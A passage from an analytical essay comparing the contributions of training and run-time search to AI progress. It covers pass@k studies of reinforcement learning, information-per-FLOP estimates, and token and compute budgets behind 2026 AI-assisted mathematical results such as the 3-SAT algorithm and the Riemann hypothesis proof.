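If this trend applied to long agent tasks, a job that cost 50 percent of the human price at launch would cost about 4 percent of that price a year later. It might not apply, since the five benchmarks consist of exam questions and games. Agents also have to read files, run programs and recover from mistakes, and the cost of those steps may fall more slowly.

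Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also found evidence that buyers aren't seeing such savings. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for the models' quality. The adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half, but the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped. This supports Ord's point about the bill per task. However, Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those that may have leaked into training data moves it by 0.49 log points a year.

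Roodman and Zhu probably reach different results because they follow different buyers. A buyer who only needs last year's performance can switch to whichever model now provides it most cheaply, while one who moves to each new reasoning model pays for its longer answers. The falling price of a fixed score is strong evidence that improvements in models, software and hardware can eventually replace expensive inference. But it is much weaker evidence about how a new capability first appeared, because the first model to reach a score may have needed a very expensive search.

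### Comparing models at the same fraction of human cost

To separate larger tasks from more search, researchers would have to test successive models on tasks of many lengths while limiting each model to the same fraction of the human cost. Let h(m, φ) be the longest task that model m completes half the time when it can spend at most a fraction φ of what a person would cost. If the old model used fraction φ₁ and the new one uses φ₂, then

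h(new, φ₂) ÷ h(old, φ₁) = [h(new, φ₁) ÷ h(old, φ₁)] × [h(new, φ₂) ÷ h(new, φ₁)]

The first bracket is the gain at an equal fraction of human cost, and the second is the gain from spending a larger fraction. In the invented example, suppose model B could do only two-hour tasks if limited to 5 percent of the human cost. Its eightfold gain would then be a twofold gain from a better model multiplied by a fourfold gain from higher spending. Model A's eightfold gain would come entirely from a better model.

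Nobody has published such a series for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues matched the token budgets but had no human times. METR has those times but doesn't limit its time-horizon runs to a fixed fraction of human cost. The NanoGPT study compares models with people at equal cost, but only on one problem. Running METR's tasks with limits of 1, 10 and 100 percent of the human cost would provide most of the missing data, especially if the results included tokens and FLOP per hour of human work. If horizons at the 1 percent limit have grown as fast as the published ones, Greenblatt is right about most recent progress. If they have grown much more slowly, a large part of the progress came from spending more on each hour of work, as Ord suspects.

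## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out existing ones

DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved about five times as many AIME problems after reinforcement learning (RL) as before. The base model may already have been able to solve most of them, but only once in many attempts. If so, pretraining supplied the ability, and RL reduced the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. If the base model couldn't have solved them in any practical number of attempts, part of the ability came from RL, through the model's scored attempts during training.

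### Pass@k

To tell these cases apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Averaged over a set of problems, it is the same as coverage, the measure used for repeated attempts above. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Since p is unknown, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one:

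pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

On a single problem, the model with the higher success rate per attempt (p) is ahead at every number of attempts (k), but over a set of problems the order can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2 percent of the time. After RL, it solves seven of them half the time and never solves the other three.

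| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 35% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

After RL, the model solves about as many problems in one attempt as the base model does in 22, but it can no longer solve three problems that the base model can. When both models get 60 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more.

### Base models that catch up

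Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions that other teams had trained by RL. They used six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to the AIME, and allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some and 1,024 on others. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming problems and problems with images gave similar results.

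More training widened the gap. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, another RL-trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved all of those and four more. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model choose existing lines of reasoning more often without adding new ones. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k, because the smaller model learned reasoning that it hadn't produced itself.

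*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After RL, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. Much of the gain from short RL runs came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

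### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' lead on the AIME, but not the whole pattern.

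Too few attempts cause the opposite error. If a model fails 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be nearly 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their RL-trained model solved four AIME problems that its starting model had missed in 64 attempts. According to the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

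With unlimited attempts, the comparison would be meaningless, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The relevant question is whether training could plausibly have found the solution. According to the project page, RL might find a solution with a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, given millions of attempts, but is very unlikely to find one with a chance of 1 in 10 billion. Even a success rate of 1 in 5,000 is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. RL gives that person a new practical ability, even if the base model could already produce every step of the solution.

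### Problems the starting model never solved

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, tried much longer training. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on tasks that included mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. To stop the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The team reported that the model learned to solve problems that the starting model could not.

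Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but both ProRL and the starting model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested. Overall, long RL let the model solve some new problems, mostly outside mathematics, but it lost more than it gained. Of all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never did and failed on 175 that the starting model could solve.

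Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested one of the three puzzles, a planning task called BoxNet. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its pass@1,024 mostly fell on mathematics but rose from 34 to 51 percent on BoxNet, although the training contained no such puzzles. To explain this, they model an LLM as first choosing a general strategy and then carrying it out. In their account, RL makes some strategies more common on every kind of task, which helps where a useful strategy was rare and hurts where the task needs one that RL has suppressed. Pass@k can therefore rise at large k even if RL adds no new strategy.

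Samples of the Qwen3 model's reasoning partly fit this account. After RL, the model used an average of 2.7 different strategies in 16 attempts at a question, down from 3.2. But 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. With so few attempts, many of those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

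In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present better evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. They used puzzles based on an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by coloured patterns. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions in that language during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

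Ordinary RL failed too, since it had no successful attempts to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model learned to write partly correct programs, but fewer than 1 percent passed every test.
2. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps almost nothing changed, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

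The model had learned general programming in pretraining, but it learned the method that solved these puzzles through RL. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models did well on harder versions and on problems that combined skills they had learned separately, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

RL may also add more when a model has to use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Of 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 5 that the starting model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed 1 that the starting model had solved. These numbers are too small to show the genuine expansion they claim, because a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent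 of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, the model gained 3 and lost 3.

Chess allows more control, because researchers can decide exactly what a model sees in pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

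When a model can't solve a problem even once during RL, a teacher can supply a solution. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. Before the RL in each round, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The new reasoning came from the teacher's solutions, and RL then trained the model to use it reliably.

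More attempts per problem can also help RL find rare successes. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts include a solution 8 percent of the time and 512 attempts include one 92 percent of the time. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 for a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and it began to improve again. They argue that RL with few attempts loses abilities because an update can lower the probability of correct answers that were not among the attempts. Some of the limits that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from limited exploration during training rather than from RL itself.

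### Information per FLOP

Another approach is to estimate how much information RL gives a model, as Toby Ord does in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is trained toward the correct one. Specifying a token takes up to about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

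In RL with a right-or-wrong score, the model has to write a whole attempt to get one result. If attempts succeed with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when half the attempts succeed, and only 0.08 bits when 1 in 100 does.

| Type of training | Tokens per result | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 |
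| RL on hard mathematics | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1 million | at most 0.000001 |

An RL token takes about 8N FLOP and a pretraining token takes 6N, so pretraining provides at least 40,000 times as much information per FLOP as RL on hard mathematics, and 4 million times as much as RL on long agent tasks. Ord himself summarizes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

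R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during RL, so right-or-wrong scores could provide at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes. Pretraining its base model provided about 5.5 terabytes, at 3 bits per token. The scores couldn't have contained all the mathematics in R1-Zero's answers, but they could easily have steered the model towards better use of what it had already learned, since choosing one approach out of a million takes only 20 bits.

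This supports the idea that RL draws out existing abilities but doesn't prove it, because, as Ord points out, some bits of information are more useful than others. Much of what pretraining teaches is the exact wording of text that hardly matters, such as a hasty comment on a discussion board, while the result of an RL attempt is nearly always relevant to the task.

Finer feedback also provides more bits. A score for how many of 20 tests a program passed carries up to 4.4 bits, and separate right-or-wrong marks for 20 steps carry up to 20. Both are far below the 30,000 bits from pretraining on 10,000 tokens, but finer feedback can provide some information where coarser feedback provides none, as in the robot puzzles. Marking steps with another model takes extra inference compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts as part of the RL budget.

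A more basic objection is that a learner can gain ability through computation, without new outside information. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go over 29 million games, whose results carried at most 29 million bits, less than 4 megabytes. It learned mostly from the results of its own search. The number of bits in the scores therefore doesn't limit what a model can learn through RL, although learning from one score per attempt is much slower.

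Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits how broadly RL improves a model, so that RL produces deep skill in the tasks developers train on and less improvement elsewhere. The results of Cheng and colleagues are consistent with this. RL on mathematics consistently improved performance in mathematics, but its effects on other subjects varied. In many of those subjects, the performance of the Qwen and Gemma models changed in opposite directions after training on the same problems.

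### How the gains grow with RL compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where C is RL compute, R₀ the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. With a start of 20 percent, a ceiling of 70 and B = 1, the model reaches 45 percent at C_mid. Ten times as much compute adds 20 points, and another tenfold increase adds only 4. As with the o1 charts, the scale itself forces the curve to flatten near 100 percent, so the S-shape alone doesn't show that RL runs out of things to teach. A ceiling well below 100 would be more informative.

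The starting model has a large effect on these curves. According to the survey, a large mixture-of-experts model matched an 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the RL compute. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, success rose faster with RL compute in models pretrained on more text, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Better pretraining makes RL more productive, which is evidence against treating the two as separate sources of ability.

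The best division of compute between pretraining and RL also changes with the total available. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. When compute was limited, it was better to improve the starting model first, but with more compute, extra RL helped more than extra pretraining. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Predictions from small runs can also fail. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of their fitted curves depended on the training mixture and the subject. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests such predictions against runs with ten times the compute.

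### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and very little RL. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the Qwen3 model made 1.6 million attempts of at most 16,384 tokens each, so RL used at most about 0.1 percent as much compute as pretraining on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. The corresponding upper limit for R1-Zero was 2 percent. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested a ratio roughly a thousand times as large as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

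Developers have published few figures for newer frontier models, so it is hard to know how far the small studies apply to them. With a thousand times as much RL, a model can pass through many stages, each making the next reachable, as happened on a small scale with the robot puzzles. But if developers use the extra compute on problems the model can already solve occasionally, the extra training may do little more than help it solve them reliably.

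Yue and colleagues later reported the same pattern in models with up to 72 billion parameters and, in a preliminary test, in Magistral Medium, which was close to the frontier in reasoning in mid-2025. That makes model size alone a less likely explanation for their results, but Magistral Medium is only one model, and frontier models have improved greatly since then. On the project page, the team writes that more scale could still change the outcome and that they were comparing R1-Zero with its base model to find out.

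## What new mathematical results show about run-time search

AI systems solved several famous open problems in the second half of 2026. A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the same or similar problems, but nobody had solved these open problems before, so the models can't have stored the solutions as facts. They may still have stored everything the solutions are built from, including the relevant theorems, the standard techniques and a sense of which approaches are promising. How much work was left to do at run time depends on how long and how widely the models searched, and companies have disclosed only some of that information.

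### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps that take n complex numbers to n complex numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere.

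On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* identifies the model as Fable 5.

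*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked about the counterexample a few days later, replied that none was known. This is consistent with the answer not being stored as a fact. But the question was about the conjecture's history, so the reply doesn't show how much work Claude would have needed to find a counterexample.

The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is very quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. A three-dimensional map consists of three polynomials, and at degree 5 each has up to 56 coefficients, for a total of up to 168. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps, too many to check one by one. A search has to rule out nearly all of them in advance by assuming the map has some special structure,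 and choosing that structure takes judgement.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many tokens or agents the search used, or how long it took. The map is also short, so we can infer almost nothing from its length about how much computation was used to find it. A model with good enough judgement might have found it quickly.

### Fourteen million tokens for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

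An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The run would cost $700 at Claude Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million tokens, though the internal model may be more expensive.

This budget was not unusual, since McFadyen and colleagues had already let models use up to 100 million tokens on a single cybersecurity exercise. Almost any research group could have afforded to spend 14 million tokens searching for the algorithm with an older model, which suggests that the improvement in the model mattered more than the length of the run. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which also suggests this. But the evidence is weak because nobody has reported how often older models tried and failed.

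Anthropic doesn't say how long the run took, how many agents shared the tokens, what the prompt contained or how many other runs failed. The number of failures could change the estimate of the search's size the most. If one run in 50 succeeded, the whole search took 700 million tokens.

### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Claude tried to prove the hypothesis at least twice in 2026.

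The first attempt, in August, had almost no mathematical guidance. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks over a day and a half. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens and produced a new lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line, but no proof of the hypothesis.

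The records of this run show that one subagent worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes, found that its planned route didn't work, and reached a result by a route that its instructions hadn't suggested. Anthropic's list of abandoned approaches includes a side theorem that passed review but didn't help with the main result. Anthropic's published record leaves out the model's private reasoning, so much of the run-time search is still hidden.

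The successful attempt started from much more. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about it at length. The letter's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to a similar setting where they might prove the full hypothesis. From there, by Alpöge's account, Claude took the work much further.

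*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains the decisive step. Stepanov's method proves a related statement about curves using polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, so Claude's idea was to imitate them with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Theta lifts weren't new, but Claude found a new way to use them. One of the dead ends in August was a "theta tower", which appears to use the same tool for a different purpose.

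Alpöge hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, so human guidance can't account for all of it. But the comparison with August doesn't show what caused the different outcome, because the second attempt had an expert and OpenAI's new result, and may also have had a stronger model and far more tokens.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how many tokens, how many agents or how much computing power the proof took.

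### A floor from the length of the proof

The proof has about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. At an assumed 10 to 20 tokens per line, the proof is 170 to 340 million tokens long, which is a rough minimum for the tokens Claude generated. The table applies the 2N rule to both 10¹¹ and 10¹² active parameters because Claude's size is undisclosed. It compares the results with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and includes other runs with published token counts.

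| Run | Output tokens | FLOP at 10¹¹ active parameters | FLOP at 10¹² active parameters | Fraction of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT, core algorithm | 14 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/360 million to 1/36 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, August attempt | 31 million | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/160 million to 1/16 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, final Lean text only | 170 to 340 million | 3.4 to 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 to 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 1/29 million to 1/1.5 million |
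| Fermat's Last Theorem, translation into Lean | 6 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 1/830,000 to 1/83,000 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 130 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1/38,000 to 1/3,800 |

The Riemann figure counts each line once, as if the model had made no mistakes. It leaves out failed attempts, the chain of thought, everything the agents read, and an unpublished prose draft of more than 250,000 pages. At about 660 tokens per page, the draft alone would add 165 million tokens.

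The floor could also be slightly too high, because programs can generate some of the code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that about 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines were generated boilerplate. In an extreme case, theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean library of 240 million lines that confirms the Riemann hypothesis numerically up to a height of 10⁸. The library is 14 times as long as Alpöge's proof but contains no comparable discovery.

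The Fermat project shows more clearly how much work each line took. Claude agents translated a known proof into Lean over 11 days in August 2026, and people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. According to Anthropic, the agents used about 6 billion output tokens, or 460 for every line of the final proof. They made mistakes even with a published proof to follow. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had wrongly assumed certain denominators were bounded, and the second agent abandoned its planned approach.

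At the same rate, the Riemann proof would have taken 7.8 billion tokens, which is 23 to 46 times the floor. The search for the argument would add to that total. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, suggests how many tokens such a search can take. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI reports that its agents resolved the problem after about 88 hours and approximately 130 billion output tokens, which is 380 to 760 times the Riemann floor. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, about 4,100 agents would have been writing at any moment.

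Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that the Riemann proof's length and six-week timeline point to large-scale parallel computing. The length alone doesn't show this, because a single copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce 340 million tokens in 39 days. But at the Fermat project's rate, 22 copies would have had to write nonstop from 6 October to 16 November, and a wide search for ideas would have needed many more. The blogger guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times the computation behind a personal project that cost $1,300, or about $1.3 million worth. At $50 per million tokens, that is between the cost of 7.8 billion tokens ($390,000) and the cost of 130 billion ($6.5 million).

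Even the largest of these estimates is far below the compute of a training run. A model with 10¹² active parameters would have to generate 500 trillion tokens to use 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 29 million tokens for every line of the Riemann proof. But if only a millionth of the training compute went to the relevant mathematics, as in the Llama 3.1 example above, that part of training used 10²¹ FLOP. At the Fermat rate, the model used 1.6 to 16 times as much on this one proof.

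Maier reports that Alpöge expects the argument to be massively simplified. If it is, the length of the shorter proof would give a much lower floor, although the compute used for the original would be the same.

### How good the guesses had to be

The Riemann proof required run-time work. The model had to write it out, and both the August attempt and the Fermat project suggest that it made many false starts first. But no amount of run-time compute would have been enough without good guesses.

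The proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, so each takes about 21 lines, or roughly 310 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁵⁰ texts of that length. Many different texts would prove the same lemma, but even if 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them did, a random guess would succeed with probability 10⁻⁵⁵⁰.

If the whole project used 130 billion tokens, as the Navier–Stokes run did, the model could make about 510 attempts at each lemma, so it would need to succeed about once in 510 tries on average. With 7.8 billion tokens, it would need to succeed about once in 31. Random guessing would succeed far less often, and training and human guidance have to account for the difference. The model can also learn from error messages and from lemmas it has already proved, so its success rate on the first attempt at each lemma could be lower than these averages.

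Lean makes such a search much more practical because it can check each lemma separately, so the agents can build on those that pass. Checking also takes little compute. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. But Lean doesn't show whether a correct lemma helps prove the main theorem, as with the unused side theorem from August. Choosing which lemmas to prove also takes judgement, which the calculation above leaves out.

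### Giving an older model the same budget

An experiment could separate the contributions of training and search by varying the model and the token budget independently. 3-SAT would be a good problem for it because the successful run was small, and a hundred runs at $700 each would cost about $70,000. Researchers could give an older model the same prompt and tools as the October model, block access to anything published since, and check the results with Lean.

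The older model should get 14 million tokens in some runs and 1.4 billion in others. If it succeeded about as often as the October model at 14 million, the main obstacle was that nobody had run such a search. If it succeeded only at 1.4 billion, a search 100 times as long could replace the missing training. If it never succeeded, the newer training was essential for any search of practical length. The October model should also get 1.4 million tokens in some runs, to show how much it depends on a long search. Anthropic would have to use the original weights, because the training data of later models may contain the published algorithm.

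For the Riemann hypothesis, the experiment would also have to vary the human guidance. One group of runs could start from Alpöge's simplified setting and OpenAI's October result, and another from only the statement of the hypothesis. This would be much more expensive, and a few failures would be weak evidence that the model can't succeed, because it might succeed only once in a hundred runs.

A single problem might also happen to suit one model. A fairer test would use a set of open problems chosen in advance and count the tokens spent on failures as well as successes. OpenAI reports that its agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, and counting only Navier–Stokes would leave out more than half of them.
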